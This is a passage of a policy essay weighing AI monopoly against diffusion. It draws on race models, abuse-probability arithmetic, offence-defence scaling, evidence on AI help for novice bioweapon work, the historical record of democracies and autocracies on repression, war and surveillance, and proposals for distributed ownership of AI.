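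Bostrom and colleagues also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its reply. Such a record is a good reason not to suppress whistleblowers and eccentric scientists, but it may not be a good guide to actions that could kill millions of people, because very few individuals have ever been able to take them.

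### More competitors may take more risks

In the unilateralist's curse, each person's chance of making a mistake is fixed. In a race, that chance can rise with the number of competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

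Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut raises the risk of disaster by *ε* if the team wins, which it does one time in *n*. These effects balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

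This model assumes that the first AI settles everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams respond to each other only through self-interest. The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams (*e*) and when skill matters more (*µ*). Extra teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

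*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models how fast laboratories race through the last stage of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to devote to research, the period would stretch to 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. These numbers aren't forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories race at that speed.

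In Gan's model, adding laboratories makes each one race harder, but sharing research slows them down. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. However, the catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out terrorists and other attackers, who could also read the published findings.

Fear of a rival's monopoly can make a race more reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Manhattan Project scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it couldn't. Bostrom thinks that if they had found a 1% chance, they might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Nazi Germany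 would get one first.

Like other arguments about racing, these models concern accidents rather than abuse.

### One holder against a hundred

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to abuse. If *n* independent holders each abuse the technology with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A single holder might have a 10% chance of abusing it. If a hundred holders each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one abuses it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the expected number of abuses is one.

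Still, abuse by a monopolist might cause a total loss, while abuse by one holder among a hundred might do much less harm. If the monopolist has a 10% chance of abuse and a total loss is 100, the expected loss under monopoly is 10. If the hundred holders are expected to commit one abuse between them, and harms add up, the expected loss under diffusion is the average harm per abuse. Diffusion is therefore safer only if defenders keep that average below 10, or a tenth of the total loss. In general, this fraction is the monopolist's chance of abuse divided by the expected number of abuses under diffusion.

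If total loss means the death of everyone, a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals for a week causes far less than a tenth of that loss, while a pandemic that kills a billion people causes more than a tenth. If any single abuse could cause total loss, the comparison is between a 63% chance of abuse under diffusion and a 10% chance under monopoly. Diffusion would then be as safe as monopoly only if each of the hundred holders had about a 0.1% chance of abusing the technology, a hundredth of the monopolist's.

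The holders may not be independent, however. They might all be more tempted in a crisis, or copy one another:

| How the hundred holders behave | Chance of at least one abuse | Expected number of abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 1% each | 63% | 1 |
| 0.5% each in calm times (90% likely), 5.5% each in a crisis (10% likely) | 45% | 1 |
| All make the same choice | 1% | 1 |
| Independently at first, but each abuse inspires half of another on average | 63% | about 2 |

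If a single abuse could destroy everything, holders who all behave alike are much safer than independent ones, because either all of them would abuse the technology or none would. If harms add up, behaving alike leaves the expected loss unchanged only if each abuse does the same damage. A hundred simultaneous attacks could overwhelm hospitals and police that would cope with one, so the average damage would probably rise. Copycats would lower the threshold from a tenth to a twentieth. Bostrom expects some, since the first attack would show everyone what was possible. Holders might also deter one another, as nuclear states try to, which would lower *p*.

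Using the same AI can also create dependence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure. If a hundred defenders use the same model to screen for attacks, an attacker who finds one blind spot can get past all of them.

### Why biology may be harder to defend than software

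Whether defenders could keep the damage below a tenth depends on the offence-defence balance, which can change as both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, further investment by the two sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

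Better AI for both attackers and defenders could make software much less secure before making it more secure. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has about 90 to use (10% of the 900 the defender missed). If each finds half, the attacker has 250. If each finds 99%, the attacker has only about ten. Even ten flaws may be enough for a serious attack, and a repair protects only the people who install it.

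In biology, defenders might never reach the favourable part of that curve, because vaccines cost more to copy than software fixes. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* adds that attackers could release two pandemics at once more cheaply than defenders could prepare for several. Attackers might also create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. According to the essay, antibiotics and ordinary outbreak monitoring would probably fail against it. The essay concludes that spreading AI widely for defence would backfire if even one cheap weapon of this kind exists.

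A group that only wants to kill people doesn't need to defeat an army. A commenter on the essay argues that a terrorist cell could never defeat one, because bioweapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. This may be right, but it only addresses whether a cell could seize power.

The claim that a single attacker could kill everyone also needs much more support than the claim that one could cause a terrible pandemic. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations are scattered and live in different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. The case against diffusion doesn't depend on extinction, though, since a tenth of the total loss is enough in the example above.

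### How much AI helps small attackers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million geniuses. If the geniuses follow instructions, they are in effect mercenaries. One of the five main risks he lists is that terrorists or other rogue actors could use some of them to cause destruction on a far greater scale.

AI would be especially dangerous here if it gave the ability to make a dangerous virus to people who want to use one. Making one takes years of training, and most people who complete it have careers and reputations to lose. Most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill, the patience or both. If AI supplied the skill, more people would be able to attack, which would raise *n* in the formula. *p* would also rise, because the newcomers would be more dangerous on average than trained virologists, not having gone through the years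 of study and supervision that put off or expose many unstable people.

The best direct evidence so far doesn't show that AI makes novices better at laboratory biology. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. About four people with AI help completed the main tasks (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubles or halves a novice's chances.

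The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind the current ones. Developers have been more worried in their assessments of later models, particularly about attackers who already have expertise and money. But those assessments aren't randomised laboratory trials with novices, and there seems to be no such trial of 2026 models. The February result shouldn't reassure anyone about today's systems, but it does suggest that good written advice may not be enough to make someone competent with cells and pipettes.

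### The power needed to prevent diffusion

The main objection to preventing diffusion is that it requires the power that opponents of monopoly fear. Somebody has to be able to watch everyone else and defeat anyone who refuses to stop building dangerous AI. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* accepts this. It expects America and China to nationalise their leading laboratories, and argues that the two countries should work together to keep offensive AI away from everyone else before it becomes cheap.

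Bostrom admits that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He has three replies. A surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties and reveal only the information each official legitimately needs. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. And even if surveillance made tyranny more likely, protection against mass destruction might justify that risk. He doesn't claim these replies settle the matter, and says his paper leaves out other important considerations.

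Divided permission is the most promising of the three, because it is meant to reduce the danger from the guardian rather than persuade people to accept it. It's similar to Buterin's proposal that chips should need signatures from three international bodies. But the parties would have to stay independent during an emergency, when a frightened public might want them to hand over their keys. The second reply has the same weakness, since a panicking government could still use a system built carefully in calm times.

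Supporters of concentration can also argue that living under it wouldn't be so bad. The essay suggests that AI would make a good life so cheap to provide that everyone could have one even if only a few of the people in control were slightly generous. The commenter objects that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. The commenter argues that ordinary people gained political power when firearms made a peasant dangerous to a knight, so cheap offensive weapons in many hands are a good thing.

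The commenter is right that generosity is a poor substitute for power, since people who depend on it can lose everything when their rulers change their minds. But pathogens differ from firearms. An uprising with rifles needs many willing people, and it can threaten a ruler without threatening everyone else. One person could release a virus without anyone's support, and it would kill ordinary people as readily as the powerful.

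The power a government needs to prevent dangerous AI also depends on where the technology can be stopped. As long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, a government could limit diffusion by supervising those companies and the supply of advanced chips. If better algorithms let small groups train equally dangerous models on ordinary computers, the government would have to monitor homes and offices, which would be much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon.

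## The case that democracies are safer holders, and their record

If preventing dangerous AI requires a government powerful enough to monitor homes and offices, most people in democracies would want that government to be elected. Many also want elected governments, or companies that answer to them, to build the most advanced AI first.

The argument for democracies rests on accountability. Rulers who abuse power face consequences if their victims can vote them out, sue them or talk to a newspaper. Autocrats answer to fewer people, and can often bribe or frighten those few. A democracy is therefore less likely than an autocracy to abuse the same power, even if elected politicians are no kinder than dictators. Someone can accept this comparison and still want nobody to have a monopoly.

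### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory explains rulers' behavior by how many people they have to please. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) assumes that every leader wants to stay in office and describes each political system with two numbers. The selectorate, *S*, is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition's size depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the coalition a few dozen generals and officials.

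A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. Ten supporters would prefer to split the money and get $100 each, but a hundred would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when there are 50 of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count human rights and the rule of law as public goods, so a leader who needs many supporters should protect them, if only because that is the cheapest way to satisfy so many people.

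The size of the selectorate affects how loyal supporters are. Someone who helps a challenger take over can't be sure of a place in the challenger's coalition. In the model, the chance of getting one is *W*/*S*, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the size of the selectorate. If the ruler needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, a defector has a 1% chance of keeping any privileges under the next ruler. If the ruler needs 500, the chance is 50%. Supporters in the first system will therefore put up with a great deal, and the ruler can give them less and keep more.

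The model assumes everyone has the same tastes, so it misses abuses that a majority would enjoy. A leader who needs half the electorate has little reason to spare the other half if persecuting them is popular. Foreigners have even less protection, because they are not in the selectorate. King Leopold II of Belgium had to work with an elected parliament at home. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed only a small armed force, and his rule there probably killed millions of people. The same man ruled far more brutally where he needed fewer supporters, which supports the theory. But Belgian voters did very little for the Congolese until foreign campaigners had publicised the killings for years.

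Selectorate theory also gives a reason to worry about democratic leaders. It holds that rulers do best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, so elected leaders have a motive to reduce the number of supporters they need to stay in power. A technology that could replace soldiers and officials might let them do so.

### Autocrats whose colleagues can remove them

Other Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev from power in 1964 with the support of the secret police. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983. The political scientist Jessica Weeks thinks such cases show that scholars have exaggerated the difference between democracies and autocracies. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she argues that the institutions of some dictatorships let insiders hold a leader accountable for decisions about war.

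The University of Wisconsin–Madison profile *Jessica Weeks* describes her four types of autocracy. In a "machine", influential politicians surround the leader, and in a "junta", military officers do. A "boss" or "strongman" has nobody who can restrain him. If the leader controls the secret police and appointments, his colleagues can't safely ask one another whether they would support his removal, and they may lose their own jobs if he falls. Weeks also finds that civilian insiders are more sceptical of using force than military officers are, so a junta might punish its leader for being too cautious.

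This is a good objection to the claim that autocrats answer to nobody, but it does less to show that they are safe with transformative technology. Khrushchev's colleagues objected to his erratic decisions and his treatment of them, but not to the police state they helped him run. Insiders may stop a leader from starting a reckless war, but they usually benefit from repression. *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (2020) also replies to this research that domestic constraints are generally stronger by default in democracies, even though individual leaders can loosen or tighten them.

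Weeks's distinction also means that an autocracy can become more dangerous without changing its official ideology. China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and if Xi Jinping's colleagues can no longer remove him, he faces a weaker check than his predecessors did.

### The argument for a democratic lead

Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a large state on national security when his country of geniuses appears. That country can take ten actions for every one that anybody else can. He worries, among other things, that a dictator or a rogue company might control that country and use it to dominate the world.

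Amodei had already proposed a response in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he admitted that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead, even a temporary one, by building AI quickly, securing its supply of chips and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Amodei also ranks the actors he fears, and he doesn't exempt democracies. In his 2026 essay he wants them to use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like autocracies, such as mass surveillance of their own citizens.

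Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a more urgent version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its holder a decisive military advantage. He also warns that a dictator who got it first could become impossible to remove, because AI systems could test every citizen's loyalty and robot soldiers would never mutiny. He argues that a democracy with a two-year lead over China could afford to slow down to make its systems safe, while one with a two-month lead would feel it had to race.

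Amodei, who runs an American AI company, and Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund that bets on AI, both have a stake in the matter. Their argument also depends on more than democracies abusing power less. If being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, a temporary lead could become a monopoly without anyone deciding that it should. Autocracies aren't necessarily aggressive, but even a rival with no plans to attack anyone might take desperate risks if it expected permanent subordination. The leading country would also have to remain a democracy for as long as its lead mattered.

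One advantage of Amodei's coalition over a single democratic holder is that its members could restrain one another. But most leading AI companies are American. The Netherlands could refuse to sell America more chip-making machines, which would hurt future production but wouldn't stop an American government from using the chips it already had.

### Repression and killing at home

There is good reason to think that democracies are less likely than other governments to kill their own citizens, a pattern political scientists call the domestic democratic peace. Christian Davenport, in *The Promise of Democratic Pacification* (2004), tested it on 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. He separated restrictions on political and civil liberties, such as bans and curfews, from violence, such as torture and killing, because a government might give up one and keep the other. He measured democracy by how tightly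 other institutions constrained the executive.

Strong constraints generally went with less repression of both kinds, but they also made it more likely that a government would combine few restrictions with a lot of violence. Countries that were still becoming democratic tended to become more repressive, especially by restricting liberties, although they avoided the highest levels of killing. Riots, civil wars and foreign wars made repression worse, and often affected it more than democracy did. Davenport's *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (paperback 2010) covers the same countries and years, and finds that electoral participation and competition generally reduced torture and mass killing, while other aspects of democracy had no consistent effect.

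These studies compare whole countries, so they can't easily show why democracies are less violent. Elections might restrain rulers, or they might give opponents a peaceful way to get what they want, so that rulers have fewer riots to put down. Political Violence at a Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) describes a test that used African data to compare how governments responded to the same kind of challenge, such as a violent anti-government riot or a strike at a privately owned mine. Democracies were no less likely than other governments to respond with lethal force.

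The finding is preliminary, and Africa may be unusual. But if it holds elsewhere, democracy protects people partly by making them less threatening to their rulers. That protection could fail when a government does feel threatened, as it would nearly all the time if it believed AI had put engineered viruses within reach of any small group.

The most famous evidence that democracies are safer is the political scientist Rudolph Rummel's estimate of how many people governments murdered between 1900 and 1987. His count includes deaths from forced labour and deliberate starvation but excludes soldiers killed in combat. *Death by Government* (1994) puts the total at about 169 million, and attributes about 138 million to totalitarian governments, 29 million to other authoritarian governments and 2 million to democracies. Most of the democracies' victims were foreigners, many of them killed in bombed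 cities.

Rummel's figures are unreliable. He collected high and low estimates from other people's books and chose a figure in between, so bad sources could pull his totals up. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's numbers for communist Yugoslavia and found them far too high. Rummel also attributed about 39 million deaths to Soviet labour camps, while the Soviet records that historians have since examined list fewer than two million camp deaths between 1930 and 1953. The records are incomplete, but Rummel's figure could be right only if they omit most of the deaths.

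Even so, if totalitarian governments killed only a quarter as many people as Rummel thought, they still killed about 17 times as many as he attributed to democracies. Colonial deaths could change the comparison more. Rummel later raised his overall total to 262 million, partly by adding 50 million deaths under colonial rule, which is a very rough guess. If democracies such as Britain and France were responsible for half of those, their total would rise from 2 million to 27 million. Totalitarian governments, at a quarter of Rummel's original figure, would have killed about 35 million. (His revision also added 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958–62, which pushes the comparison back the other way.)

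The evidence that democracies rarely murder their own citizens in large numbers holds up despite the criticism of Rummel's data, but the broader claim that they rarely murder anyone in large numbers depends heavily on how one counts people they ruled without giving them a vote.

### What democracies do to foreigners

War is a more direct test, because enemy civilians have no vote and few other ways to punish the government attacking them. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Downes examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He found that democracies were no less likely than autocracies to attack civilians deliberately or use force without trying to spare them, and by some measures were more likely.

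Downes attributes most attacks on civilians to two motives: desperation to win a long and costly war while losing fewer soldiers, and a plan to annex land whose inhabitants might resist. Elections may strengthen the first motive, because a leader who has promised victory must answer to the families of dead soldiers at the next election, while enemy civilians have no vote.

During the South African War of 1899–1902, the British army burned farms and put the families in camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and at least 14,000 black Africans died. In the First World War, Britain and its allies blockaded food shipments to Germany. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 and dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki five months later.

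Defenders of democracy can point to the occupations that followed World War II. The United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, and within ten years both had elected governments that ran their own affairs. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe for four decades. This history matters because supporters of a democratic lead in AI expect democracies to use their advantage briefly and then share it. But the United States wanted West Germany and Japan as allies against the Soviet Union. A democracy whose AI left it without serious rivals would need allies less, and so would have less reason to be generous to defeated countries.

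A democracy's monopoly on advanced AI is therefore much less reassuring for most of the world's people than it sounds. If the United States held the monopoly, about 95% of the world's population would be foreigners who depended on the goodwill of American voters who might know little about them. A Kenyan or an Indonesian with a grievance against the American government does not have the representative, court and vote that an American has.

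### Whether voters punish undemocratic behaviour

Elections restrain leaders only if enough of a leader's own supporters would desert them over an abuse of power. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested this in a nationally representative survey of 1,691 American voters in 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices, each between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied at random in traits such as age, race, profession, party and policies. In seven of the choices, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, for example that a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

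Graham and Svolik assume that voters dislike both undemocratic behaviour and policies far from their own. A voter deserts an undemocratic candidate only if they dislike the candidate's behaviour more than they dislike the opponent's policies. As the parties move apart, deserting means accepting policies further from the voter's own, so fewer voters will do it.

An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average vote share from 50% to 38.3%. But many of the random pairings were unrealistic, such as two candidates from the same party. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that Americans usually see, the penalty was only 3.5 points, so a candidate who would otherwise have received 54% of the vote would still have won.

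Party loyalty explains much of the difference. When the two candidates came from different parties and neither took an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8% still did, so the candidate lost only about 13% of those supporters. Respondents punished undemocratic candidates from the other party more readily than those from their own, and Democrats and Republicans showed this double standard about equally.

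In an earlier round of questions, the vast majority of respondents had correctly identified the same positions as undemocratic. They just cared more about other things, and even punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes than for violating democratic principles.

A real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, gave similar results. The Republican candidate assaulted a journalist the day before the vote. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those of people who voted after the news. He won, and only voters in politically moderate areas punished him by voting across party lines.

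Voters might react much more strongly to a president who used AI to spy on judges than to the undemocratic positions in the survey, which were fairly mild and in some cases legal. A penalty of 3.5 points can also decide a close election, and politicians who fear a close election may behave better. But leaders who dismantle democracies often do so through small, technically legal steps, each of which their supporters can excuse. A leader could introduce AI surveillance in the same way, beginning with suspected terrorists.

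### Abuse that voters don't know about

Voters can't punish what they haven't heard of. In March 1971, burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers. One document mentioned COINTELPRO, a secret FBI programme to disrupt political groups. After more revelations in the press, the Senate set up an investigation in 1975 under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee, as it became known, described several programmes that had lasted for decades:

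| Programme | What the agency did | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | Spied on, infiltrated and sabotaged civil-rights, left-wing and white-supremacist groups | 1956–1971 |
| Mail opening (CIA) | Opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters in the United States | 1953–1973 |
| SHAMROCK (National Security Agency) | Obtained millions of private telegrams from three companies | 1947–1975 |

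The FBI also tried to ruin Martin Luther King. In 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion to kill himself. Presidents of both parties had asked the FBI for information about their political opponents, so changing the party in power didn't end the abuse. Americans voted in seven presidential elections while SHAMROCK was running, and almost none of them knew it existed.

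Once the abuses were public, the checks worked reasonably well. Congress created permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required agencies to get a special court's approval for much of their spying inside the United States. Individuals faced very little punishment. A jury convicted two senior FBI officials in 1980 of authorising illegal break-ins, but President Reagan pardoned them the following year.

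The reforms didn't fully last, either. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that it was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The special court had been approving this since 2006, in secret and after hearing only the government's side. A court that works this way is a weak check, even if its judges are independent. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

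Courts are weaker still when the victim is foreign. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, was on holiday in Macedonia at the end of 2003 when police there mistook him for a terrorist suspect. They handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for about four months. American courts dismissed his lawsuit because hearing it would have exposed state secrets. He eventually won a case in the European Court of Human Rights, but only against Macedonia.

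In all these cases, the check began with a leak, a theft or a reporter. This dependence is a serious weakness if AI systems replace the people who might have leaked. It also means that a democracy's record always understates its abuses, because some remain secret. Autocracies presumably hide even more, so this doesn't reverse the comparison.

### Democracies that stop being democratic

Davenport's *Trumping the Domestic Democratic Peace*, written when Donald Trump was first running for president, raised the problem of a democratic leader who openly favours repression. Research on democracy and repression describes what democratic institutions usually do, but gives much less guidance about what happens when the leader wants to weaken them.

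The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures democracy by combining the judgements of thousands of scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Marina Nord, David Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, which have effective courts and legislatures as well as fair elections. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and advancing in 18. Six of the ten countries new to the declining group are in Europe and North America, including Britain, Italy and the United States.

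The American decline matters most for a democratic lead, because the United States would be the likely leader. V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years, and rates its overall level of democracy about the same as in 1965. Its score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, to the lowest level in more than a century. Elections have stayed about as good as before, so Americans can still vote a president out, but Congress does much less to constrain one between elections.

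Expert judgements can be wrong, and gloomy experts may mark a country down for conduct they would once have overlooked. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. Their data ended before Trump's second term, so it can't show whether V-Dem is right about the United States in 2025. The worldwide number of democracies also changes slowly, and fell only from 88 to 87 that year, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*.

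Even a low risk of democratic decay adds up if a country's lead lasts. A democracy with a 1% chance each year of becoming an autocracy has about a 26% chance of becoming one within 30 years. Whoever took over would inherit the AI systems, data centres and surveillance that an elected government had built for good reasons. The lead might also raise the yearly risk, since controlling the country would be worth more to anyone thinking of seizing it.

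Democratic decline can be reversed. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, and that ten of the 18 countries now democratising had recently been in decline. But these recoveries happened when governments had only ordinary technology and still needed many people to carry out their orders.

### Whether late correction is good enough

Defenders of democracy can concede nearly all of this and still say that correcting abuses late is much better than never correcting them. For example, the British campaigner Emily Hobhouse visited the camps in South Africa and published a report in 1901. The opposition leader denounced the army's methods, the government sent a commission of women to inspect the camps, and death rates fell sharply within months. Although the victims couldn't vote, some voters cared about them and were free to say so.

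China's famine of 1958–62 killed tens of millions of people. Local officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, newspapers couldn't report the truth, and the government kept taking grain from starving villages. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Such a government would hear about the hunger sooner and fear the next election. A free press is better at stopping sudden disasters than familiar ones, however. Sen also pointed out that democratic India tolerated ordinary malnutrition and disease that killed more people over the years than China's famine did.

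Autocracies sometimes correct themselves, but in a democracy people outside the government can reopen a case it would rather forget, which gives victims more than one chance at redress. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, three years after Stalin's death, but he spoke in a closed session and left out many of the victims. Soviet citizens couldn't pursue the matter much further until the late 1980s. In 2021 a Russian court ordered the closure of Memorial, the best-known organisation documenting Soviet repression.

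This reply is convincing for abuses like COINTELPRO but less so for a transformative technology, because late correction works only while someone can still remove the people responsible. The FBI spent 15 years sabotaging political groups, but it never gained the power to cancel an election or ignore Congress, so Congress could still act when it found out. A government with a decisive lead in AI might gain that power in far less time. Its citizens could rely on democratic checks only if they learned within months what it was doing with its most capable systems, from inspectors or employees it couldn't silence.

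## The case for distributed ownership, and what owners control

Citizens might have only months to stop a government with a decisive lead in AI, so it would help if they already held something the government needed. Today that is mainly their labour, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Advocates of distributed ownership expect AI to do much of that work, so they want people to own part of the technology instead. Owners would have an income that didn't depend on a job, money to pay for lawyers, newspapers and political campaigns, and a personal reason to resist anyone who threatened their rights. And a would-be dictator who needed the owners' consent to use the technology couldn't rule without them.

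### Property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the economist James Meade imagined an economy so automated that output rose while the market value of labour fell. Most income would then go to the machines' owners. If only a few people owned them, the rest might have to compete for jobs as their servants. Meade thought that unions that forced wages up would leave more people without work, and that taxes high enough to equalise incomes would weaken the incentive to work and invest. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", in which private property is widely owned, and wanted to create it partly by taxing large inheritances and gifts. He also wanted the state to own some of the nation's capital.

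In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), the philosopher John Rawls objected that a welfare state can pay decent benefits and still leave a small class in control of the economy and, indirectly, of politics. A property-owning democracy would instead spread capital and education widely from the start, so that fewer people needed assistance later. Owning assets also makes it easier to oppose the government, because people who live on benefits depend on it for their income.

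Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, makes a similar argument about AI. He thinks who owns the technology and has control rights over it may matter more to democracy than misinformation does, because rich owners can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that people without assets might be in danger because states and companies look after ordinary people only while those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on income tax gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its citizens more productive. If AI did the work, the government could live on taxes from AI companies, and schools would be mostly an expense. Drago and Laine suggest watching for governments to rely more on corporate taxes, which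 supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, as a warning sign.

They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than countries with more varied economies. But not all rulers of such countries neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

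The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think fear of revolt makes some oil-rich autocrats generous. One example is Oman's sultan, who came to power during a long rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. Norway avoided the resource curse without a revolt, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But it was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil.

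Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, except those that were already fairly democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them less democratic.

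Pensioners also don't fit the simplest version of the theory. They do little work that a government can tax, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Drago and Laine can accept this, since voting is one way to threaten a ruler's hold on power. The curse is therefore most worrying where votes have little influence, or where AI reduces their influence.

Drago and Laine don't think handing out money would be enough, because a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind states that didn't. They would rather develop AI that makes people more productive than AI that replaces them, and eventually give everyone AI systems that answer to their own users.

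### What people would own

"Distributed" AI can mean that many people hold shares in AI companies, have access to models, or possess the chips that run them. People could hold shares directly or through a public fund, and they could rent access to a model or have their own copy. Each arrangement gives them different powers:

| What people have | Who can cut them off | Who can change what the AI does | Who can outvote them |
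|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI company | A government that seizes the shares | The company's directors and managers | Founders with extra votes, or larger shareholders |
| A claim on a public fund | The government or legislature | The directors and managers of the companies it invests in | The fund's trustees, or a majority in the legislature |
| Rented access to a model | The company, or a government that gives it orders | The company | Customers have no vote |
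| A copy of an open-weight model | Nobody, as long as they have chips to run it | Each person can change their own copy | They need nobody's vote |
| Chips | A government, or whoever supplies the electricity | Whoever owns the chips | They need nobody's vote |

### What a shareholder controls

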